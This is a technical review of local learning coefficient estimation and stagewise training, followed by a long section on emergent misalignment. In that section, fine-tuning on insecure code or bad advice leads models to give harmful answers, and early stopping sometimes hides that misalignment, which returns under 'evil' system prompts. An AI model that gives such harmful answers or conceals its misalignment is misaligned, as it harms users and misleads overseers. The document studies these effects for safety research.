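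On the toy surface ½(1 − ab)², the weights whose loss is within δ of the minimum form a thin strip around the curve ab = 1, with a width proportional to √δ. The LLC is ½ at every minimum, because steepness affects only the constant c. Rescaling the weights therefore changes the sharpness but not, in theory, the LLC.

### Estimating the LLC by sampling

The usual estimator measures how much the loss rises when random noise moves the weights around w*:

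κ̂ = nβ × [average loss of the sampled weights − L(w*)]

Here n is the number of training examples and β is the inverse temperature. The samples should come from a distribution with density proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²)

which favours weights that have a low loss and lie close to w*. In a direction where the loss is ½λx² and γ is negligible, the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ) for any curvature λ. Multiplying by nβ gives the correct contribution of ½.

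Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws the samples by taking noisy gradient steps, starting from w*:

w → w − (ε/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + random noise of variance ε

It has three main settings:

- The *step size* ε controls how far each step moves the weights.
- The *inverse temperature* β controls how strongly the loss pulls the samples towards low-loss weights. Raising nβ makes the estimate reflect a smaller neighbourhood.
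- The *localisation strength* γ acts like a spring that pulls the samples back to w*.

These settings affect the estimate. In a direction of curvature λ, a long chain of samples contributes

[nβλ/(nβλ + γ)] × 1/(2 − q), where q = (ε/2)(nβλ + γ)

This is close to ½ only if nβλ is much larger than γ and q is small. Shallow directions therefore contribute less than ½, and steep ones can contribute more. If q reaches 2, the chain diverges, as gradient descent does above its stability threshold. The estimate therefore depends on curvature even though the LLC does not. On the toy surface, with εnβ/2 = 0.01 and small γ, a chain that stays close to its starting point gives about 0.505 near (1, 1) and 1.0 near the much sharper minimum (10, 0.1).

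### Stages in two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues applied this estimator to checkpoints of two transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters. The other, with about 50,000, learned linear regression from example pairs in its input. They smoothed each LLC curve, calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and placed a boundary wherever the slope was close to zero. They then looked for changes in the networks' behaviour and internal structure.

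| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned to predict each token from the one before it |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common short sequences and began to use token positions |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads began to focus on the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, which continue patterns from earlier in the text |
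| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | The model learned the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | It learned to infer the rule from the examples |
| LR3 and LR4 | 40,000–126,000 and 126,000–320,000 | It got worse on unusually large inputs, and many normalisation weights shrank to zero |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | No significant change found |

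The behavioural measures do not use the LLC, so their rough agreement with the boundaries is fairly good evidence that the plateaus are more than noise. The evidence would be stronger if Hoogland and colleagues had predicted the changes instead of searching for them after dividing up the runs. They also trained a one-layer language model, which had similar early changes in behaviour at step 900. But in that model, step 900 was the second LLC boundary, because the estimate also fell between steps 400 and 900. They did not investigate why it fell.

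The idea of stages comes from Bayesian statistics, where the preferred region of weights is roughly the one with the lowest *free energy*, nL + κ log n, where n is the number of examples, L is the loss and κ is the LLC. With little data, a region with a higher loss can be preferred if its LLC is lower. A region whose loss is 0.01 lower and whose LLC is 10 higher becomes preferred when n/log n reaches 1,000, at about 9,100 examples. This theory has no optimiser or learning rate, so it cannot predict how a stage boundary should move when the learning rate changes. Hoogland and colleagues use it as motivation and say that its connection to ordinary training is not yet understood. It also most naturally explains rises in the LLC, whereas their estimates fell during stages LM3, LR3 and LR4.

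They acknowledge that the boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the smoothing, the tolerance for treating a slope as zero, and the choice between steps and log steps. A peak or trough has zero slope on either scale. A pause in a rising curve counts only if its slope is below the tolerance, and whether it is can depend on the scale. A given slope per step is about 19 times steeper on the log scale at step 17,000 than at step 900.

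Hoogland and colleagues also measured the curvature of the regression model's loss, using the trace and largest eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives. These statistics showed only one of the four boundaries. Curvature began to fall around step 20,000, while the LLC was still rising, and began to rise around step 120,000, while the LLC was still falling. Hoogland and colleagues explain that the steepest directions dominate these statistics, so they miss finer changes in degeneracy. The comparison shows that the LLC estimate contains different information, but it doesn't show that the LLC's boundaries are correct.

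### Testing a boundary against both learning rates

The training learning rate η and the sampler's step size ε are easy to confuse, especially since both were 0.001 for Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer language model. Changing η changes which weights training passes through, while changing ε affects only how the estimator measures the saved checkpoints. A stage boundary could come from either setting, so it has to persist under changes to both.

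Hoogland and colleagues repeated each main experiment with five seeds, which changed the initial weights and the order of the batches. LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five language runs, but LM5 split into further stages in three of them. All five regression stages appeared in every run. This is good evidence that the stages were not accidents of one seed, but these runs did not vary the learning rate, its schedule, the batch size or the optimiser. Another group of regression models had a maximum learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.003, but they cannot isolate the effect of the learning rate because they also had different training data and accidentally lacked one of the usual weight matrices.

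The language model is simple to test because its learning rate was constant. If the stage boundaries reflect the loss surface, halving η, with Adam's running averages adjusted as described earlier, should move them from steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 to about 1,800, 13,000, 17,000 and 34,000. The regression model is harder to interpret because its learning rate rose for the first 250,000 steps and then fell. Its first three boundaries came during the rise and its last during the fall. A run at a constant rate would show whether the schedule contributed to them.

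One can test the sampler by keeping the checkpoints fixed, halving ε and doubling the number of sampling steps, so that the chains have about the same time to explore. The boundaries should stay at the same training steps. The test needs to include checkpoints on both sides of each boundary, because a step size that works well late in training can fail earlier. Hoogland and colleagues warn of this and checked their settings on some earlier checkpoints as well as the final one.

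### What a calibration plateau shows

Carroll and colleagues describe a more detailed calibration for the regression transformers in the PCA example. They tried a grid of step sizes and inverse temperatures on selected runs and checkpoints, and plotted the estimate against the step size ε. They looked for a plateau, a range of step sizes over which the estimate hardly changed. Within that range, they chose the largest workable nβ, to get closer to the theoretically recommended value, and then the largest ε, to shorten the chains. This gave nβ = 30 and ε = 0.00005, with γ = 0.01. For the final estimates, they ran 8 chains of 4,000 steps from each checkpoint and discarded the first 2,500 steps from each chain, leaving 12,000 samples.

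Carroll and colleagues also tested whether the chains had settled. The average loss drifted by less than 1% within the retained samples for 16 of 25 checkpoints and by less than 2% for 22. The chains at some final checkpoints from runs with few training rules had not settled. The Geweke diagnostic, a standard convergence test, suggested that most chains were far from settled, but they disregarded it because it reacted to trends too small to matter in practice. Disregarding it seems reasonable for comparing large differences in the LLC, but less so for locating a plateau, where the slope itself is small.

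The estimate can be wrong even when it plateaus across step sizes. With these settings, a direction of curvature 1 reaches nearly its full contribution before the discarded steps end. A direction of curvature 0.1 has reached less than half of its full contribution by step 4,000, and much shallower directions contribute almost nothing. If few directions lie in the intermediate range, the estimate barely changes with ε, even though it leaves out many shallow directions. Running more chains of the same length would reduce the random error but not recover the missing directions.

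Carroll and colleagues trained with a single learning rate schedule, which rose to 0.003 over the first 50,000 steps and then stayed constant. The turns away from the general solution at steps 2,570 and 14,700 therefore both happened while the rate was rising. The second turn came after 5.7 times as many steps as the first, but after about 33 times as much training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over the steps.

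### Checkpoints that are not minima

The LLC is defined only at a minimum, and Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that most checkpoints are not minima. They found that strong localisation gave stable estimates throughout training, but they describe the reason as an open problem. They raise the possibility that the estimator gives the LLC of a different loss function, one that has a critical point at the current weights.

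Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out what happens on a straight slope with gradient g. The samples drift downhill, so their average loss is below the checkpoint's and the estimate is negative:

κ̂ = −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ

The local learning coefficient is estimated by sampling weights near a checkpoint. If the loss gradient at the checkpoint isn't zero, the sampler can drift toward lower loss, which lowers the estimate. The estimate can therefore rise during training because the gradient shrinks, even if degeneracy doesn't change. A stronger penalty for moving away from the checkpoint reduces this error, but it also reduces the contribution of shallow directions.

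The training learning rate can have a similar effect. As in the river-valley picture, noise from a high learning rate raises the checkpoint's loss, L(w*), while the samples settle near the valley floor. If the noise raises that loss by 0.05, the estimate falls by 0.05nβ, which is about 1 for nβ = 22 and 500 for nβ = 10,000. Lowering the learning rate would then raise the estimated LLC even if the network stayed in the same valley. Estimating the LLC after running the same short learning-rate decay from each checkpoint would help test for this.

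Cai avoids subtracting the checkpoint's loss by using the variance of the sampled losses:

κ̂ = (nβ)² × variance of L(w)

Adding a constant to every loss does not change the variance of the losses, but measuring each loss on a small batch adds noise, which the factor (nβ)² magnifies. On a toy loss of u², whose LLC is ½, this noise raised the estimate to 6.83. Cai therefore measures the loss at each sampled weight setting on several batches, estimates the noise from the differences between batches, and subtracts it. The corrected estimate was 0.58, close to the 0.55 expected at that step size.

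Cai then trained five small networks on MNIST for 100 epochs and calculated five estimates from the same samples. The table gives their averages.

| Estimate | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minus the checkpoint's loss | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Average minus the lowest sampled loss | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Average minus the lowest loss sampled at epoch 100 | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |
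| Variance, uncorrected | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| Variance, corrected for noise | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

Of the five estimates, only the noise-corrected variance falls and then rises, with its minimum between epochs 37 and 49 in all five networks. Defining stages by turning points would therefore give a boundary there with this estimate and none with the other four. The correction is important because noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40.

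The turn is still not firm evidence of a change in degeneracy. It appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of network and localisation width, but removing the part of the loss variation due to the local slope usually eliminated the late rise. Cai therefore treats the measure as a width-specific diagnostic, not a true LLC. All five networks were also trained at a learning rate of 0.01, so the experiment tests the effects of the estimator and the seed but not of the learning rate.

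In one of Cai's toy experiments, the estimate also levels off at the wrong value. On the loss u²v², whose LLC is ½, the standard estimator stayed at about 0.394 as the localisation width 1/√γ increased from 5 to 50, even with noiseless losses and the exact minimum. Cai's formula for perfect sampling at the same temperature gives about 0.444 at width 5 and 0.463 at width 50. The chains had probably stopped being affected by the localisation term without exploring the wider region it allowed.

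### Sampler settings in a study of grokking

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested whether the time a network takes to grok (generalise long after fitting its training data) depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53 and analysed the 168 that grokked. The slope was negative, as predicted, but the fit was weak.

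Lakkapragada repeated the test on 60 very small networks that pass through several transitions as they learn to store more features than they have dimensions. He defined a transition as a stretch of the smoothed loss curve that accounted for at least 10% of the total drop. The fitted slope was positive under this definition, but negative when he detected transitions with a cruder method that didn't smooth the curve. He calls the experiment inconclusive, which is fair, since the sign of the slope depended on how transitions were detected.

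He tuned the sampler separately for these tests and for three others, which measured how the LLC grows with the difficulty of a problem.

| Experiment | Step size ε | Localisation γ | Sampling steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.003 | 5 | 500 |
| Storing many features | 0.0005 | 1 | 400 |
| Polynomial regression | 0.001 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Low-rank linear networks | 0.001 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Autoencoders | 0.00001 | 1 | 2,000 |

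Separate tuning is sensible, but it makes the estimates hard to compare across experiments. The paper calls ε the "learning rate" and doesn't report the learning rate used in training. The training learning rate matters because the grokking hypothesis includes an effective temperature that depends on it and on batch size. Varying both would have tested the hypothesis directly.

In the low-rank networks, theory predicts an LLC of 100r − 0.5r² for rank r, and the fitted curve included the terms 87.3r − 0.43r². The fit has the predicted quadratic form, but both coefficients are about 13–14% too small. The polynomial estimates were also lower than predicted. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs to a short interval lets different coefficients produce the same function, but two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval. The sampler is a more likely cause. At x = 0.5, x²⁰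 is less than one millionth, so changing its coefficient barely affects the loss, and that direction is effectively flat for a short chain. Above degree 499, some directions are also exactly flat because there are only 500 training points.

### Other measures that change shape with the learning rate

No study described here compares LLC curves at several training learning rates, but Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, made that comparison for other measures. They argue that many measures meant to explain generalisation are fragile, meaning that small changes to training can alter them greatly while hardly affecting the test error. Their main example is the path norm, which combines the sizes of the weights along every route from a network's input to its output. Like the LLC in theory, it is unchanged by the layer rescaling described earlier.

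In one experiment, ResNet-50 networks were trained on 100 to 50,000 examples from Fashion-MNIST, and their path norm was plotted against the number of examples. With SGD and momentum at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm was near 10⁵ for the smallest training set and fell steadily as the set grew. With Adam at the same rate, it was near 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. With Adam at 0.001, it started between 10⁵ and 10⁶ and fell by four orders of magnitude. Each point comes from a separately trained network, so a bend in the curve does not mark a stage of training.

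A separate plot, closer to the LLC studies, shows the path norm over training epochs. After the networks had fitted all their training data, the path norm fell slowly with SGD and kept rising with Adam at 0.01. With Adam at 0.001, it first dropped quickly and then rose moderately. The test error stayed on a similar scale in all three cases. Dividing these runs into stages by the slope of the path norm would give different stages for each recipe.

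Zhang and Louis consider the objection that a good measure should change with the optimiser, since the optimiser affects what a network learns. They agree that the measure should change when the learned function changes, and recommend comparing networks at matched points, such as when each first fits all its training data. For the LLC, this would mean comparing runs at equal training loss as well as at equal training time.

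Their work shows that insensitivity to rescaling is not enough to make a measure robust to the learning rate, though it does not show that the LLC is fragile. They also describe a control for networks with normalisation layers, in which a modified training schedule makes the weights grow while the network's predictions stay the same at every step. The true LLC should also stay the same, but an estimate with fixed ε and γ could fall, because larger weights make the loss shallower in each direction and so give the spring relatively more influence. Applying this control to saved checkpoints would show how much of a falling LLC curve could come from growing weights alone.

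## Emergent misalignment during fine-tuning as a test case

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a small, specialised dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with hidden security flaws and found that some of them then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Other researchers have since described it as a sudden transition, as one solution prevailing over another, and as a product of the optimiser, so it is a good test case for the checks described so far.

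Most of these studies use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and train a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the adapter's rank and α is a fixed scaling factor. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, a rank-1 adapter has 10,240 adjustable weights instead of 26 million. The loss landscape for training is then a function of the adapter's weights, so changing the rank changes the landscape as well as the training run.

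### A rotation in the adapter

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter in the middle of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model gave misaligned answers to 9.5% of test questions after training on bad extreme sports advice, 16% after bad medical advice and 21.5% after bad financial advice. In a rank-1 adapter, B and A are single vectors, so researchers can follow their directions through training. Turner and colleagues found that the adapter learned the directions needed for misalignment within a narrow window of steps. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the change appeared both in the adapter's weights and in how misalignment responded to scaling, across several model families and sizes.

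To detect a rotation, they compare the vector v at step t with its values five steps earlier and later:

cₜ = cosine of the angle between (vₜ₊₅ − vₜ) and (vₜ₋₅ − vₜ)

A straight path gives −1 and a complete reversal gives +1, so a turn appears as an upward spike.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the measurement on the financial data. For the rank-1 adapter they followed the earlier recipe, with a learning rate of 0.00002 and α = 256. They found a spike near step 200, but none when they later trained the same model on good advice and then on bad advice again. They also report that the spike did not coincide with a rise in misalignment. That comparison is weak because the spike comes from the rank-1 run, while the misalignment scores they cite come from rank-32 runs with half the learning rate and α = 64, which made the scaling factor α/r 2 instead of 256.

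The spike's height also depends on the learning rate. If the path makes a right-angle turn spread evenly over 10 steps, the cosine rises from −1 to −0.71 at the middle of the turn. At half the learning rate, the same turn takes 20 steps and the cosine reaches only −0.92. The five-step window has to grow as the learning rate shrinks, or the transition will seem to fade in a learning-rate sweep.

Noise can produce a spike even when the path does not turn. If each step has a steady part of length d and an independent random part of length s, the cosine is about −5d²/(5d² + s²). When d falls from half of s to a fifth of s, the cosine rises from −0.56 to −0.17, although the path is still straight on average. A null model with the run's ratio of d to s would show how large a spike to expect from noise alone.

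Finding the transition in several model families is good evidence that it is not specific to one network, but each model has a different loss surface. Varying the learning rate on one model would be a better test of whether the transition comes from the surface. If it does, halving the rate and stretching the schedule to match should move a spike at step 200 to about step 400.

One result already suggests that the adapter's form matters. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research update by Soligo and Turner, reports that a steering vector (a single trained vector added to the model's activations) did not go through the transition seen in adapters. Soligo and Turner suspect that the transition is an artefact of learning several components at once. The toy surface makes this plausible, since its plateau comes from multiplying two small weights, and a single weight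 c with loss ½(1 − c)² approaches its target without a plateau. The analogy is loose because adapters usually start with only one of their two factors at zero.

### Two endpoints for the same training data

A model trained on bad medical advice usually becomes misaligned in general, though it could learn just to give bad medical advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why by building both the general and the narrow solution and comparing them.

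The general solution needs only ordinary fine-tuning. According to the research update, the resulting model gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions and bad advice on about 60% of medical ones. The narrow solution was harder to obtain. Adding good advice from other fields did not produce it. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. When the bad share was about a twelfth, general misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

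Soligo and colleagues therefore added a penalty and minimised

L(θ) + λK(θ)

where L is the loss on bad medical advice and K is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions on other subjects move from those of the original model. With a large λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

They compared the two solutions in three ways, for a steering vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter:

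- They scaled the trained weights up and down and measured L. The general solution reached a lower loss, and did so with smaller weights.
- They added noise at right angles to the weights. L rose faster for the narrow solution at every noise level.
- They removed the penalty from a narrow solution and continued training. The model became generally misaligned.

The first result follows in part from how the endpoints were built. If ordinary training finds the minimum of L, no other point can have a lower L, including one found by minimising L plus another term. A commenter on the update likewise noted that adding a loss term should be expected to worsen the training loss. The experiment also shows that the gap is real and persists at every scale of the weights. The gap could have been zero if some narrow solution had fitted the medical data equally well.

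The return to general misalignment is more informative. At the narrow endpoint the two gradients balance, so ∇L = −λ∇K. Removing the penalty therefore leaves a slope in L unless ∇L is zero. Training followed that slope to general misalignment, so no barrier kept it near the narrow endpoint at the learning rate used. Another commenter asked whether high loss separates the two solutions, and the update does not settle this. Soligo and colleagues could check with little extra work by plotting L along the return run. If L never rises, the run is a low-loss path between the solutions, and they are not separate basins under the definition that allows curved paths.

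The noise test is harder to interpret. The formula is

x′ = √(1 − ε²)x + εy

where x is the trained weights and y is noise at right angles to x. If y has the same length as x, the size of the disturbance grows with the size of the weights, and the narrow solutions tend to need larger weights. On two bowls of equal curvature, an adapter twice as long would move twice as far and lose four times as much. Relative noise does have the advantage that enlarging B and shrinking A by the same factor changes nothing. Repeating the test with noise of equal absolute length would show how much of the difference comes from curvature.

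The choice of λ also matters. With a smaller λ, some models gave no misaligned answers but became generally misaligned when Soligo and colleagues scaled up the trained weights. The general direction was present but too weak to affect the answers. Soligo and colleagues sensibly left these models out of the comparison, but this means that "the narrow solution" refers to the one found with a strong penalty.

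Training for many epochs on about four examples also produced a narrow rank-1 adapter, without any penalty. The adapter gave bad medical advice less often, and models trained this way sometimes answered in Mandarin. Training one of these adapters further on the full dataset would test whether the return depends on the penalty. Soligo (2025) also acknowledged in a talk that the stability and efficiency measures lack a strong theoretical basis, and that nobody had yet used them to predict how a model would generalise.

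Different datasets can also lead to different general solutions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted a "misalignment direction" from the activations of differently trained Olmo models. The directions from medical and financial training were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. The endpoint comparison therefore supports a claim about bad medical advice in the settings tested, and extending it to insecure code would require building a second pair of endpoints.

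### Comparing runs at the same loss

If one learning rate produces more misalignment than another, it may have led to a different kind of solution, or it may only have taken training further. A *matched-loss comparison* separates these possibilities:

1. Save checkpoints throughout each run.
2. Measure the loss on a fixed set of training examples and the misalignment rate for every checkpoint.
3. Plot misalignment against loss, and compare the runs only over losses that both of them reach.

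If the curves coincide, the setting affected how far training had progressed, and if they stay apart, it affected which solutions the run passed through. Both cases occur on the toy surface. From (0.1, 0.1), runs at any small learning rate follow the same line, so runs with equal loss have equal weights. The two runs from (2, 0) reached almost zero loss at different minima.

Jason, Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney (2026) used this kind of comparison in the largest test of optimisers so far. Their main sweep covered all 128 combinations of four Qwen3 model sizes, four optimisers, four datasets and two batch sizes. The misalignment rate varied sevenfold between optimisers. It was lowest with Muon, which spreads each update evenly over many directions, and highest with Lion, which uses only the sign of a running average of gradients.

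Lower training loss generally went with more misalignment, but misalignment still differed substantially between optimisers at equal loss. Learning rate and batch size seemed to affect misalignment only through the final loss.

The adapter's shape is part of the explanation. Adam and Lion concentrated the learned change in a few directions, whereas Muon spread it almost evenly. When Jason and colleagues added a penalty that favoured an even spread, Adam and Lion produced much less misalignment at almost the same training loss. With Adam on insecure code, the misalignment disappeared. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the penalty changed the adapter's shape directly. However, Lion with the penalty still did much worse than Muon, so shape isn't the whole explanation.

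Plain SGD does not fit the pattern. It had the most concentrated changes, yet its runs stayed better aligned, and the penalty made them worse. Its losses were also so much higher that they overlapped little with those of the other optimisers, which limits the comparison. The sweep also used the optimisers mostly in their default configurations. A test that gave Muon's directions Lion's step lengths, like the one Lucas and colleagues ran with Adam and SGD, would help show which part of the optimiser is responsible.

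Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for exceptions to the rule that lower loss brings more misalignment. They fine-tuned one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on risky financial advice with 29 learning-rate schedules. Some schedules followed a cosine curve, with or without restarts, and others rose and fell in cycles. Among all pairs in which the run with lower loss also had the better alignment score, they reported the largest difference in score.

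| Test questions | 24 questions | 50 | 100 | Largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General user questions | 9.9 points | 7.0 | 5.2 | 4.1 (200 questions) |
| Questions about harm | 14.4 points | 9.1 | 4.1 | 1.5 (320 questions) |

With 24 questions, some schedules seem to give a much better-aligned model at lower loss, but most of that advantage disappears with more questions. The 29 schedules form 406 pairs, and if each schedule has only one run, the largest of the 406 noisy differences will look impressive even if no schedule is better. On the 320 questions, alignment scores and training loss had a correlation of 0.84.

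Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues note that the schedules may all have led to the same minimum, or to different minima that are equally misaligned. The loss curves from different schedules also ended close together, so the test covered a narrow range of outcomes. The negative result applies only to schedules and does not rule out better-aligned solutions at the same loss. Jason and colleagues found such solutions by changing the optimiser or adding their penalty, although on different models.

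### A lower learning rate that removed most of the misalignment

A result from May 2026 appears to contradict both studies. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 0.03 times the default learning rate. They measured misalignment as the gap in alignment score between a model trained on insecure code and one trained on secure code. The gap fell from 2.38 to 0.56 points on a ten-point scale, a 76.5% reduction, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance at writing insecure code.

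The results conflict only if 97.7% of the task performance implies nearly the same loss. It doesn't have to, because a task score can level off long before the loss does. Suppose a model chooses between an insecure and a secure completion. If it picks the insecure one with probability 0.98, its loss is 0.02. If that probability rises to 0.9999, the loss falls to 0.0001, which is two hundred times lower, but the task score rises by only two percentage points.

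| | Jason and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Schreiber and Goldstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3, four sizes | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4o |
| Training data | Four harmful datasets | Risky financial advice | Insecure code |
| Main change | Optimiser and batch size | Schedule | Learning rate, one reduced value |
| Progress measured by | Training loss | Training loss | Task score |
| Effect of the learning rate | Only through final loss | No better alignment at similar or lower loss | Much less misalignment at a similar task score |

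The simplest reading is that all three studies are right. With the same number of steps, the slow GPT-4o run covered about 3% of the usual training time. It probably stopped at a higher loss, where the results of the other two studies also suggest there would be less misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein could not check this because OpenAI's fine-tuning service gave them neither loss curves nor intermediate checkpoints. With an open model, researchers could compare the final checkpoint of a slow run with an earlier checkpoint of a normal run at the same loss. If the slow run were still better aligned, its lower learning rate would be affecting alignment in some way other than by limiting training progress.

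The studies disagree about model size. Jason and colleagues tested 12 models and found roughly the same misalignment rate in all the models above 1 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment, and only their models above 200 billion parameters were consistently affected. But Schreiber and Goldstein chose a separate learning rate for each model and trained all of them for one epoch, so the larger models may have fitted the data more closely. Comparing the models at equal loss would test that explanation. The two studies also used different datasets and test questions, which could account for some of the disagreement.

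Matching on loss has its own weaknesses. A noisy run can have the same loss as a quieter one that has learned less, which is another reason to give every checkpoint the same short learning-rate decay first. Near the end of training, the loss may hardly change while misalignment keeps growing, so small errors in the loss produce large errors in the match. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues saw the loss fall quickly and then level off for one model, Phi-4.

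### Choosing the checkpoint at which to stop

Schreiber and Goldstein's main proposal is to stop training early. They define task progress as

(S_initial − S_current) / (S_initial − S_final) × 100%

where S is a code-security score that falls as the model learns to write insecure code. They then work backwards from the end of the run to the first checkpoint at which the insecure and secure models do not differ significantly. On average, the open models had made 93% of their task progress by that point. For one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, it came at step 8 of 40.

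A difference can be real without being statistically significant. Llama-3.1-70B had a gap of 0.99 points on one seed and counted as unaffected, with p = 0.051, while Qwen3-235B had a gap of 1.02 and counted as misaligned, with p below 0.001. Searching backwards through the checkpoints also gives each one a chance to pass by luck. If the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at each of four independent checkpoints, at least one will look safe 59% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because neighbouring checkpoints are not independent. A stricter rule would set the largest acceptable gap in advance and require the confidence interval to lie below it.

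The measure of progress also affects the conclusion. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the test with medical advice, misalignment appeared, on average, after 38.6% of the progress in training loss. They contrast this with the 93% for code, but that figure measures progress in task score. Step counts are a better comparison, and misalignment did appear earlier with the medical data by that measure. The last safe checkpoint came between steps 1 and 4 for medical advice and between steps 8 and 36 for code.

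Checkpoints have to be close together to catch such an early change. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model every two steps. Malicious answers began at steps 14 to 16 with medical data and at steps 160 to 186 with mathematical data. Checkpoints saved only every 100 steps would have missed the whole onset in the medical run.

A model that behaves well at the chosen checkpoint may still have learned part of the general solution. Schreiber and Goldstein tested their early-stopped models with system prompts that encouraged bad behaviour. Under prompts such as "evil", the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, close to the fully trained model's 52–53% and well above the 21–27% of the model trained on secure code. Early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 was closer to its counterpart trained on secure code. For Qwen, stopping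 early seems to have hidden much of the misalignment instead of preventing it.

Training past the usual endpoint can change the conclusion in the other direction. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) constrains some of the model's internal features during fine-tuning. This prevented misalignment in one epoch, but misalignment returned over several. The longer runs used a constant learning rate, set at half the starting value of the earlier schedule, which fell linearly to zero. Over the first epoch, the learning rates therefore add up to the same total under both schedules, so the extra epochs are a more likely cause than the schedule change.

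### Low rates and selected questions

All these comparisons depend on measuring how often a model misbehaves, and the rates are often very low. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, the research organisation FAR.AI describes an experiment in which misalignment peaked at an adapter rank of about 50. The overall rate was around 2%, and the write-up warns against strong conclusions.

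If a model gives misaligned answers 2% of the time, a test with 400 answers will contain about eight. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% with 80% power takes about 2,300 independent answers per model. Repeated answers to the same eight questions provide less evidence than independent ones, because they show little about how the model would respond to other questions. A sevenfold spread over many runs is much easier to establish than a difference of one or two percentage points between two adapters.

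The choice of questions can change the rate of misaligned answers more than many training settings do. Betley and colleagues' best-known rate for GPT-4o, about 20%, came from eight questions selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, the gap in alignment score between the insecure and secure models ranged from 2.1 percentage points on a question about an unhappy marriage to 32.1 on one that offered the model a wish.

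Li and colleagues offer a reason for this unevenness. They tested models on 822 prompts and measured each prompt's distance from the training data in the original model's activations. Closer prompts drew more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. A test set near the training data will therefore give a higher misalignment rate than a distant one for the same model. Rewriting the training data in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, lowered misalignment by 52.5% on average even though the content stayed the same.

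A fixed set of questions still allows a fair comparison between two optimisers if both models respond to the same questions in similar proportions. Reporting results separately for near and distant prompts is an easy way to check this. Training several seeds per setting is just as important. *Open problems in emergent misalignment* recommends at least a couple, because models trained in the same way can differ in how misaligned they become. Llama-3.1-70B's gap was 0.99 points on one of Schreiber and Goldstein's seeds and 2.06 on the other, so a single run at each of two learning rates could have shown a twofold difference even if the learning rate had no effect.
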